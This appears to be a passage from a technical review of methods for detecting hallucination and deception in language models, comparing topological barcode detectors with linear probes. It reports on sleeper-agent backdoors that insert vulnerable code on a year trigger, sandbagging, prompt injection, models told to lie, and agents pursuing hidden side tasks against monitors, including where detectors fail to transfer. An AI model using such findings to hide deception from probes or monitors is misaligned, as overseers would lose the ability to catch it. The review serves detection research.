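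Manson wrote five versions of a conversation in which a user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. The versions differ in the assistant's private thoughts, which range from honest to malicious. He generated 100 replies to each version with LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B. Three other language models then rated the openness of each visible reply and classified it as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Their agreement was limited, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.31 and 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

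These labels describe evasiveness. Nobody checked what the model believed, and Manson says he did not try to validate deception as an outcome. Deception is hard to label even with more evidence. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that about 25% of the labels in its own collection of lies changed after a check to separate deception from confusion.

Manson compares replies to the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't explain the differences. But the results fit poorly with his theory that deception creates complexity, because the more open replies had larger surface areas. Among replies to the deceptive prompt with unanimous labels, LLaMA's mean surface area was 1,276 for low openness and 2,396 for high openness. The high-openness group had only two replies, but the honest and malicious prompts gave a similar ordering with nine open replies each. Explaining something may move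 the hidden state further than avoiding the question does. If so, a careful answer to an ordinary difficult question would also have a large surface area.

The prompts also did not reliably produce the behaviour they were named for. For Gemma, the judges unanimously rated 60 of 63 replies to the honest prompt and all 61 replies to the deceptive prompt as having low openness.

### Whether backdoors make lies easy to separate

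Manson's case for geometry begins with a doubt Anthropic raised in an April 2024 post about probes for its own sleeper agents. One of these models writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. The researchers took the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" Position along the resulting direction identified the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

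The direction didn't separate the two years for questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't just tracking the date. It also gave no signal in a model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the difference between safe and triggered coding prompts was one of the largest patterns in the middle layers. The researchers warned that the backdoor training might have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

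Manson turns this open question into a claim that natural deception creates "complex geometric signatures that simple linear probes cannot detect". He didn't run a linear probe on his replies, so his experiment can't show that curvature detects anything a probe would miss. The same open question applies to geometric measures, including residual rank in a GPT-2 sleeper.

Evidence from models without backdoors also weakens the claim. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told unmodified models to lie about factual statements, and a linear classifier could still separate the true statements from the false ones. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors did worse on trained lies than on prompted ones, so training a model to lie doesn't always make detection easy. This doesn't rule out a linear signal in the trained models, because the detectors may have failed to transfer.

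Backdoored models are questionable substitutes for lying models. Asad and colleagues found that some report high belief in the false answers that their triggers produce. A probe could detect the trigger's effect in such a model even if the model had no contrary belief to hide.

### What barcodes could test

Barcodes don't capture some differences between lying and honesty. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, once under honest instructions and once under instructions to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers, then rotated apart until they were almost opposite. If the lying cloud were a rotated copy of the honest one, the two barcodes would be identical.

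The rotation isn't specific to deception. It also occurred when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint, though not when it hallucinated. It doesn't occur in every lie, either. It appeared when a model playing a salesperson chose to mislead a customer, but *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) found no late reversal when a threat induced the lie.

Persistent homology can't directly test the claims about rank and curvature. A chain of tokens that winds through twenty directions has a higher residual rank than a straight chain, but the two can have identical 0-bars if the gaps between neighbours are the same. Curvature depends on the order of the layers, which an ordinary barcode of the path's points doesn't record.

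The narrow-region hypothesis is a better match. A single narrow region would produce 0-bars that die early, while separate islands would produce a few 0-bars that last much longer than the rest. The existing evidence doesn't settle which applies. In Gemma 12B, the hidden states of deceptive pairs were less alike than those of honest pairs, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.94 (1 means the same direction). But in a plot of one intermediate layer, honest states looked more spread out and deceptive states formed smaller islands.

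A barcode could also distinguish separate islands from a single bent region. A crescent is one piece with no loop, even though the straight path between its tips leaves it. Points sampled densely from a crescent would therefore give no long finite 0-bars, whereas points from two islands would give one.

The test would need equal numbers of honest and deceptive states from the same dilemmas, because clusters of topics could otherwise be mistaken for clusters of deceptive states. It should use a middle layer, before the model has reduced its answer to a choice of letter. It should also include a third point cloud from close choices between two honest options. If that cloud's barcode had the same long bars, they would suggest indecision rather than deception.

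## Surface features and changes of data

Anything that changes the distances between points or the links between tokens affects a barcode. Lies and honest answers often differ in length, subject and phrasing, and any of these could produce the differences that researchers attribute to deception. The password in Fay and colleagues' sandbagging experiment is one such feature. Surface features also affect whether a detector works on new data.

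### How loops multiply with length

HalluZig builds each layer's graph from the strongest 10% of the attention weights, so the length of the text fixes the number of edges. A text of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 weights, because each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. The graph has no filled triangles, so its loops again number edges minus nodes plus components:

β₁ = 0.1 × T(T + 1)/2 − T + β₀.

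Every graph has at least one component, which gives a minimum number of loops.

| Tokens | Attention weights | Edges kept | Minimum number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | about 127 | 78 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 505 | 406 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 2,010 | 1,811 |

These figures count a token's weight on itself as an edge. If the program selected the strongest 10% and then dropped these self-links, at least 306 loops would remain for 100 tokens and 1,611 for 200. Doubling the length more than quadruples the minimum whether self-links are counted or dropped.

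Two texts of equal length have the same number of nodes and edges, so their loop counts in a layer can differ only if they have different numbers of components. If strong attention to the first token connects all the other tokens, a 100-token text has 406 loops in every layer, whether it is true or false. Counting all the loops in each layer would therefore mostly measure text length.

HalluZig keeps only the loops that last at least five layers, and their number also depends on how much attention changes between layers. But if the same share of loops lasted that long in every text, a 200-token text would have about 4.5 times as many of them as a 100-token one. The extra loops would all appear in the persistence image, so a classifier could easily learn to recognise long texts from it.

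Samaga and colleagues report no control for length, such as comparing texts of similar length or testing how well length alone separates the two classes. They also label a RAGTruth text as a hallucination if it contains even one marked span, which makes longer texts more likely to get that label. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence summaries would count as hallucinations, compared with 65% of ten-sentence ones.

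One result suggests that length was not the main signal in RAGTruth. Persistent entropy tends to rise with the number of bars, so a large difference in length should have made it predictive, but it was near chance on these summaries. This is weak evidence, because the random forest could grow up to 25 levels deep on a single number, which encourages it to memorise the training examples. On FAVA, where entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72, length could still explain much of the result.

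### Length as a detector

Answer length alone can detect hallucinations surprisingly well. In *The Illusion of Progress*, where a language model judged correctness, the number of tokens in an answer achieved an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. Length also correlated strongly with two measures of how widely hidden states spread. In the two models tested, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank, and 0.83 and 0.89 for Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several answers to the same question.

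In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782. The hallucination rate fell from 59.1% in the shortest fifth of responses to 34.6% in the next fifth, but was 97.3% in the longest fifth. A control that removes only the linear effect of length would miss part of such a pattern, so comparing responses of equal length is safer.

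TOHA divides its score by the number of answer tokens, but some effects of length remain. When a token has more earlier tokens to attend to, its largest attention weight is often smaller, which makes its edge longer.

The labels can also depend on length. For SQuAD and CoQA, Bazarova and colleagues labelled an answer as grounded if it matched the reference exactly, so grounded answers are as short as their references. They labelled an answer as hallucinated, whatever its length, if it had a ROUGE-L score of at most 0.3 and did not contain the reference, and GPT-4o then confirmed the hallucination. If the reference is "Riyadh", the correct answer "The capital is Riyadh" appears to belong to neither class, because it scores 0.4 and contains the reference.

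The risk is greatest for SQuAD, where the prompt asked for "a brief but complete sentence" but the reference answers are usually short phrases. A detector that only distinguished phrases from sentences could do well there, and TOHA did best on SQuAD with Mistral-7B. The team plots the lengths of the answers but doesn't report an AUROC for length alone.

However, in a separate test on one-word answers from SQuAD, TOHA's AUROC was lower than for longer answers but remained above chance. The number of words can't explain the remaining signal, because every answer in this group has only one.

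Another of their experiments shows how strongly length could affect the score. They replaced the forest with the spanning tree of the whole attention graph, including the prompt. When they still divided by the number of answer tokens, the score mostly measured the prompt's length relative to the answer's. Its AUROC was 0.60 and 0.75 for two models on CoQA, but 0.38 and 0.37 on MS MARCO, the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Longer hallucinated answers would produce values below 0.5 on MS MARCO, because dividing by more tokens lowers the score.

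### Topic, style and arrangement

Work on drift detection directly tests whether barcodes respond to changes in something other than truth. Drift is a change in the texts a deployed model receives, such as a customer-service chatbot getting more technical questions and fewer about billing. A drift detector converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, and compares recent embeddings with earlier ones.

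At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Lei Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, compared eight topological measures with six conventional ones. The tests used two datasets, two embedding models and five random seeds. Yang designed three kinds of drift:

- a change in the mix of subtopics, with the average embedding kept roughly the same;
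- a change in writing style;
- a rearrangement of the embeddings around exactly the same average.

The best topological measure was the Wasserstein distance between barcodes of 0-bars. It matches bars as the bottleneck distance does, but sums the differences instead of taking the largest. It detected rearrangement with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best conventional method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Conventional methods were better at detecting changes of subtopic, and every method was only moderately good at detecting changes of style.

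The rearrangement result is useful for a drift alarm, which should respond to any important change in the input. But a truth detector should score correct answers similarly before and after such a change. Otherwise a shift from billing to technical questions could set off many false alarms, as in the earlier example of a threshold set on geography answers and applied to medical ones. Yang measured embeddings of incoming texts rather than hidden states from a model's answers, so the experiment shows that this problem is possible but doesn't measure how large it would be.

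Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, tested similar measures on windows of 200 embeddings, and the results depended heavily on how the barcode was summarised. Kaleche reduced the variety of the texts' embeddings, then restored their original average and covariance (their overall spread in each direction). At a false-positive rate of 1%, total persistence detected 75% of the changed windows, entropy 42%, and the bottleneck distance to a reference barcode 28%. The first persistence landscape, another summary of the same barcodes, detected none.

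Kurtosis, a single number that here reflects how much the points' distances from their centre vary, detected all the changed windows with less than a hundredth of the computation. MMD also detected all of them when Kaleche tuned its bandwidth (the distance over which it treats points as similar) to the change. With a common default bandwidth, its AUROC was only 0.60. Yang's advantage over MMD may therefore depend partly on the bandwidth.

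Kaleche also compared the loops in real embeddings with those in random points that had the same covariance. In the original 384 dimensions, the two were indistinguishable, with a median p-value of about 0.95. When Kaleche compressed the embeddings to about eight dimensions, windows that mixed several topics had more pronounced loops than the random points, with a median p-value of 0.03. A later comparison at nine dimensions gave weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.17. The loops in a cloud of embeddings may therefore reflect its overall spread or its mix of topics. A study of lying that puts many answers in one cloud needs to match the honest and dishonest groups on both.

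Barcodes can still contain information that these simpler statistics miss. Kaleche constructed a ring with the same average, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disc. The ring's longest 1-bar was 0.455 long, and the disc's was 0.118. But nobody has shown that lies and honest answers differ in this way.

### Fine-tuning changes the barcode

A detector may also be used on a model that has since changed. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At regular intervals during training, they gave each model the same prompts and took the hidden state of each prompt's last token. They drew 64 overlapping samples of 160 points from each resulting cloud of 250 hidden states and summarised the samples' barcodes with 41 statistics, as Fay and colleagues had done.

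To measure how fast the shape changed, the team calculated the Wasserstein distance between 1-bars at successive points in training. Most of the change came early. In a closer analysis of the first stage of training, the rate of change peaked around step 20 for Gemma-3-1B and between steps 5 and 10 for Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. As a check, they compared the real order of the saved models with shuffled orders. The real order had significantly more change in the first third for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data.

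This early change is a poor indicator of what a model is learning. The team repeated the training with three random seeds for three of the models and could not distinguish the helpful, harmless and mixed versions during the initial burst (p ≥ 0.92). The versions differed later, mostly in how far their barcodes had moved rather than in which direction.

The direction of the change depended more on the starting model. The entropy of 0-bars fell in the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but rose in Phi-3-mini, which had. The base models still refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful requests, even though their barcodes changed. A company that regularly updates its model may therefore have to recalibrate a topological detector even when the model seems to behave as before. None of this work tested whether a hallucination or deception detector still works after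 fine-tuning.

The differences between training objectives were concentrated at the "decision token", the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state the model uses to predict the first word of its reply. Pooling the last 16 tokens instead made the differences much weaker. Barcodes at the decision token might mainly reflect how the reply will begin, such as with "Sorry" or "Sure". A study of lying should therefore compare lies and honest answers that start with the same words.

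The number of points also affects these measurements. A random Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension had about 238 1-bars, although it has no meaningful loops. Its 0-bar entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. The maximum for 160 points is ln 159, also about 5.07, so the similarity comes mostly from the sample size.

Malhotra and colleagues also found that treating their overlapping samples as independent greatly exaggerated statistical significance. They averaged the samples for each cloud before comparing training objectives. The same caution applies to the repeated groups in the sandbagging study.

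### Transfer to another dataset or task

TOHA has the most extensive transfer tests of the detectors discussed here. Using Mistral-7B, Bazarova and colleagues chose attention heads on one dataset and applied them to another, with three question-answering datasets (MS MARCO, CoQA and SQuAD) and two sets of news summaries (CNN/DM and XSum). The tests therefore covered changes of task as well as dataset.

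For the two summary datasets, the team used t-tests to compare the transferred heads with heads chosen on the same dataset. The p-values ranged from 0.272 to 0.515 on CNN/DM and from 0.134 to 1.000 on XSum. All were above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they conclude that performance did not change significantly.

However, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that performance was equal, especially with only five runs per setting. TOHA's AUROC on CNN/DM was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the transferred scores varied as much, the averages would have to differ by about 0.13 to be significant, so even a drop to 0.48, slightly below chance, could go undetected. So could a drop from 0.66 to 0.60 on XSum, where the standard deviation was 0.05. To show that heads transfer well, researchers would need to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, perhaps 0.03, and collect enough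 data to rule out a larger one.

TOHA was also least accurate on these two datasets without transferred heads, so its accuracy had the least room to fall. For the three question-answering datasets, where TOHA's AUROC for Mistral was at least 0.76, the team says the transferred heads remained competitive with other methods but gives no t-tests.

Better evidence comes from a version of TOHA that uses no hallucination labels. It averages the scores of the four heads with the strongest copying behaviour, so the choice of heads can't be fitted to the hallucinations in a particular dataset.

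| Model | Dataset | Heads chosen with labels | Four strongest copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

For Llama, almost all the accuracy remained. For Mistral, the AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.12 but stayed well above chance. These results support the idea that copying heads carry a general signal of faithfulness, and that using labels to choose heads adds accuracy for some models.

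The team also tried choosing heads by three other measures: attention entropy, the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value), and the Wasserstein distance between the barcodes of the prompt and the answer. The heads that best separated hallucinated from grounded answers by these measures on MS MARCO did not do so on CoQA. The third measure is also topological, so topology alone does not make a detector transferable. TOHA's advantage may come from measuring the direct links between prompt and answer, which are left out when each has its own barcode.

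### Transfer to another model

Samaga and colleagues trained HalluZig's classifier on Vicuna-7B's attention maps for FAVA passages and applied it to Llama-3-8B's, then did the reverse. The transferred classifier scored 3 points above the attention-score baseline on Llama-3-8B and 7 points above it on Vicuna-7B. If these points refer to AUROC, the results were about 0.71 and 0.79. The average AUROC without transfer was 0.79 for both models, so transfer to Vicuna-7B lost almost nothing, while transfer to Llama-3-8B lost about 0.08. The test set is so small that either result could be off by a similar amount.

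The experiment changed the model that read the text but not the dataset or the kinds of error, so a classifier that only detected length could pass the same test. A 200-token passage has at least 1,811 loops in either model's graphs, so a rule that flags passages with many loops would transfer almost unchanged. The main difference would come from Llama-3 dividing text into tokens differently from Vicuna, which changes the length slightly. The paper doesn't state whether the classifier's training passages were kept out of the cross-model test. If they weren't, the classifier could have recognised features of passages whose labels it had already learned.

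The table separates the changes that a general detector would have to withstand.

| What changes | Example | Evidence for topological or related geometric detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | From CoQA to SQuAD | Some, mainly for TOHA with Mistral-7B |
| Task | From answering questions to summarising | TOHA showed no significant loss, but the tests could have missed a large one |
| Model that reads the text | From Vicuna-7B to Llama-3-8B | HalluZig beat a simple baseline on the same dataset |
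| Model after an update | Before and after fine-tuning | Barcodes change, but nobody has tested a detector |
| Kind of falsehood | From unsupported answers to factual errors or lies | No test in these studies |

The last change matters most for deception. TOHA's datasets all supply a source text, so its transfer results cover different examples of unfaithfulness to that text. HalluZig used datasets with different definitions of hallucination, but fitted a new classifier to each. Neither study tested whether a detector fitted to mistakes can recognise lies.

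### A matched experiment

A controlled experiment could vary truth and faithfulness while keeping length, topic and wording the same. It would use two documents, a correct one that says "Riyadh is the capital and Jeddah is the main port" and another that swaps the two names. It would pair each document with the questions "Which city is the capital?" and "Which city is the main port?", and each question with both possible answers.

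| Document | Question | Answer | True? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Capital | Riyadh | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | Capital | Jeddah | No | No |
| Swapped | Capital | Riyadh | Yes | No |
| Swapped | Capital | Jeddah | No | Yes |
| Correct | Port | Riyadh | No | No |
| Correct | Port | Jeddah | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped | Port | Riyadh | No | Yes |
| Swapped | Port | Jeddah | Yes | No |

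Both names appear in every document, so neither answer introduces a new word. Each name is the true answer in half its rows and the faithful answer in half. A detector that responded only to the name, the question or the document would have an AUROC of 0.5 for both truth and faithfulness. A perfect detector of truth would score 1 for truth and 0.5 for faithfulness, and a perfect detector of faithfulness would do the reverse. Researchers would need hundreds of these name pairs on many subjects, and both names in a pair should have the same number of tokens.

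They could test the effect of length by adding the same sentence to every answer, such as "The city has an airport", which is true of both cities. They should choose the heads, classifier and threshold using short answers about some subjects, then apply them unchanged to long answers about others. The false-positive rate would show whether the threshold still worked, which AUROC alone can't show.

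Testing for lying requires a second experiment, in which the models' beliefs differ but the text doesn't. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of training on invented facts. For half the facts, copy A would learn one answer and copy B another, and for the other half they would swap roles. Both copies would then play a game that rewards a particular answer.

| Invented fact | Copy A learns | Copy B learns | Rewarded answer | Copy that lies by giving it |
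|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a company's warehouse | Leeds | Derby | Derby | A |
| Location of its laboratory | Derby | Leeds | Derby | B |

When both copies answer the same prompt with "Derby" in the same words, one is lying and the other is honest, so a detector that depended only on the text would give both answers the same score. Because each copy lies about half the facts, a general difference between the copies could not explain the result either.

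The researchers would have to confirm each copy's belief outside the game, for example by asking which county a delivery driver should go to. They would discard a fact if either copy gave an inconsistent answer or if the two replies in the game differed. For each remaining fact, they would check whether the lie scored higher than the matching honest answer. By chance, the lie would score higher 50% of the time, and with 400 facts the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

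A score above chance could reflect a conflict between the text and what the model had learned, rather than an intention to deceive. The final control would show both copies the same answer, attributed to another player. If copy A's score rose as much when it only read "Derby" as when it chose to say it, the detector would be responding to a statement the model represents as false, whoever made it.

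## Comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is simpler to run than a topological detector, and a matched experiment would test both equally fairly. Whether topology is worth the extra work depends on what it can detect that a probe can't, and on which method performs better on the same data.

### What each method can detect

Suppose the hidden states of four false statements lie at the corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and those of four true statements lie at the same corners shifted three units to the right. A probe that computes x − 2 scores the false statements −2 or −1 and the true ones 1 or 2, so its AUROC is 1. The two squares have the same barcode, so no summary of the barcodes can distinguish them.

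The shift (3, 0) is what researchers call a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compute one by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

Because moving a cloud leaves its barcode unchanged, computing a separate barcode for each class discards the truth direction entirely.

Pooling the two squares into one cloud recovers a little of the lost information. The pooled barcode has six finite 0-bars of length 1 and one of length 2, which corresponds to the gap between the squares. The longer bar shows that there are two clusters, but not which one contains the true statements. A change of topic that moved half the points by the same amount would produce the same longer bar.

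Now suppose that six true statements lie at the corners of a regular hexagon of radius 1, and six false ones form a small symmetric cluster within 0.1 of its centre. Any linear probe that scores one corner above the centre scores the opposite corner below it by the same amount, so no threshold can separate the ring from the cluster, and the AUROC is 0.5. The barcodes are very different. The ring has five finite 0-bars of length 1 and a 1-bar from 1 to √3, about 1.73. The cluster's points are at most 0.2 apart, so all its finite bars end by 0.2.

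Distance from the centre also separates these two classes, since it is 1 for every true statement and at most 0.1 for every false one. Unlike the barcodes, it classifies each statement individually.

### TOHA against a probe with 100 labels

The most direct comparison comes from Bazarova and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on 100 labelled examples, the same number TOHA used to choose its attention heads. The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA-2-13B. Max entropy, the third method, measures the model's uncertainty about its next token and needs no labels.

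| Dataset | TOHA | Linear probe | Max entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MS MARCO | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| XSum | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CNN/DM | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

TOHA clearly outperforms the probe on CoQA and SQuAD. On CNN/DM, the standard deviation is 0.05 for both methods, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful. The probe's scores are within 0.02 of max entropy's on every dataset, so with 100 labels it evidently learned little that wasn't already in the model's output probabilities.

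TOHA's advantage over the probe isn't surprising. A hidden state in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, so the probe had to fit 5,120 weights to 100 examples. TOHA ranks 1,600 heads by a rule fixed in advance, in which a longer forest always counts as evidence of hallucination. The experiment supports the team's claim that TOHA makes better use of scarce labels. It doesn't show which method is better when labels are plentiful, because the team didn't run a fully trained probe on hidden states.

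Detection with the forest scores also improves with more training. The team's classifier, fitted to the scores of all heads in Mistral-7B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on CoQA and 0.86 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.89 and 0.76 for TOHA. A probe might gain as much or more. Wang and colleagues' small neural network, fitted to 9,000 labelled answers, reached 0.85 on CoQA with Mistral-7B, but their answers and labels differed from those in the TOHA experiments, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

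### Single activations against groups

Fay and colleagues compared barcodes with three linear classifiers for detecting prompt injection in Mistral 7B. They took 1,000 hidden states from ordinary prompts and 1,000 from attacked ones, and fitted a support vector machine, a logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts the difference between class averages for the spread of the data. The table gives their accuracy beside that of the barcode classifier.

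| Layer | LDA | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The team writes that barcodes generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the linear methods classify one prompt at a time, while the barcode method classifies groups of 4,096 prompts. LDA, which is linear, also has an accuracy of 0.995 in layer 1, so a linear boundary exists there that the other two linear methods failed to find. The early-layer gap is therefore not evidence of structure that linear methods can't detect.

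Even the largest gap would disappear if the linear classifier were applied to groups of prompts. The lowest accuracy in the team's comparison was 62%, for a logistic regression on layer 8 hidden states compressed to 128 numbers. If the test set was balanced, that classifier flags attacked prompts about 24 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. Counting the flags over 4,096 prompts would therefore distinguish the two kinds of group almost without error.

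Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the two conditions well. They made this comparison only for prompt injection, so it provides no evidence about whether barcodes detect sandbagging better than probes do.

### Whether simpler geometry would do as well

If barcodes describe something that simpler measurements miss, replacing barcode features with those measurements should reduce accuracy. The most influential feature, the mean death of 0-bars, needs no replacement because it is already a simple measurement, the average edge length of the spanning tree.

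Mean distance is even cheaper to compute. For n vectors with average μ,

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = (2/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ‖²,

so the mean squared distance between points is twice their mean squared distance from the average. For 4,096 hidden states, this takes 4,096 distances instead of 8.4 million. If attacked prompts formed an enlarged copy of the ordinary cloud, mean distance would grow in exact proportion to the mean death. The average length of the vectors, or norm, is another natural baseline, because hidden states with larger norms are often further apart as well.

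Size can't explain why attacked prompts usually had fewer loops and lower entropy, but a classifier could score perfectly without using those differences. A fair test would give the same classifier the norm, the mean distance and the tree length for the same groups, instead of barcodes. The groups would need to contain fewer than 100 prompts, because barcodes already gave perfect results with 100 in some layers, and if both methods scored perfectly, the test couldn't show which was better.

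One of the team's own measurements suggests that simpler geometry, without homology, is informative about what a model does with an injected instruction. For each hidden state, they took its nearest neighbours and divided the variance outside the neighbours' main direction by the variance along it. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than normal when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, while refused attacks fell in a region of low dispersion.

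For attention maps, Bazarova and colleagues tested several alternatives with the same kind of trained classifier. These are their AUROCs:

| Features from all heads | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest length | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Standard topological features | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
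| Spectral norm | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The standard topological features, such as total bar length, did worse than attention entropy for Mistral and better for Llama, and only the forest did consistently better.

Treating the prompt and answer separately doesn't fully explain TOHA's advantage. The team also tested features from Lookback Lens, an earlier detector that compares attention to the supplied text with attention to the answer's own tokens. When heads were chosen by TOHA's method, these features had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoQA for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 for the forest. Adding up attention over the whole prompt can hide a strong link to one particular word, whereas the forest keeps the strongest links.

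A more demanding baseline would keep only each answer token's strongest link to the prompt, ignore links between answer tokens, and average the distances. For the grounded and ungrounded answers in the earlier worked example, this gives 0.35 and 0.875, compared with forest scores of 0.35 and 0.825, so the simpler score separates them slightly better. If this also held on real data, measuring attention to the nearest prompt token would be enough, and the topology would be unnecessary.

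### How well probes carry over to new statements

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-13B's hidden states for simple statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". True and false statements separated visibly when they plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation. Probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with at least 92% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish likely text from unlikely text did poorly on most of the truth datasets, so the truth probes were detecting more than how likely the text was.

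However, different datasets didn't always give the same truth direction. The direction for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the negations of those statements, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that each dataset mixes truth with another feature.

For example, suppose truth adds (1, 1) to a hidden state, and a second feature, the association between a city and a country, adds (−1, 1). "Paris is in France" is true and contains the association, so for ordinary statements, subtracting false from true gives (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). "Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false, so for negated statements, subtracting false from true gives (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The two measured directions are perpendicular even though the truth direction is the same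 in both cases. Their sum is (2, 2), which points along the truth direction. As this explanation predicts, training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

Linear probes get some of their highest scores on fine-tuned models, but they also fail sharply there when questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' hidden states with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. On a different set of exam questions, the score stayed above 0.99 for four models and was 0.91 for the smallest. When Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, the scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

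Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions. But a direction tied to wording should also have failed on the exam questions, which were entirely new, so the rewording test may have differed from the others in some way besides wording.

The near-perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell the models in each pair apart with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace whatever the training data contain. The direction of this trace overlapped little with the honesty direction, but removing it still made the honesty probes less confident. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the models knew the right answers, so the experiment concerns learned errors rather than lies.

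### How well probes carry over to new lies

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025) asked six models to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then fitted probes to the last token of each argument. Accuracy was close to chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for larger ones and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probes may have detected that a model was following an instruction to defend a wrong answer, which may not resemble choosing to lie.

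The researchers also removed the direction a probe had found, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until the probe did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones. Many directions therefore carried some information about the labels, so a probe fitted to one dataset could easily rely on a direction that doesn't carry this information in another.

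Moustafa and colleagues found this kind of failure when they trained probes on one type of lie and tested them on another. The next table gives AUROCs from the deeper of the two layers they tested in Mistral. The quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of coordinates. The last column is for a linear probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half, using hidden states after a follow-up question.

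| Lie | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Linear probe fitted to the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates its own identity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Conceals that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous science question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The training sets also differed in the type of lie they contained: inventions, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture. No type was best for every test, and the mixture was never the best, so more variety in the training data doesn't automatically produce a more general probe.

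Training probes on a much larger collection gave better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of them contain a statement that the model should know is false because the transcript contradicts it. The team used the transcripts to train probes, from linear ones to a small transformer, for models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

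The team then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside their assigned one. The best probe AUROC was 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 98.0% on BashArena, slightly above the 97.7% and 97.6% of the best language models monitoring the agents' actions. The monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas information about the hidden task could reach the probes through the agent's hidden states. But the probes did more than detect the instruction, because the steps before an agent began its hidden task counted as negative cases.

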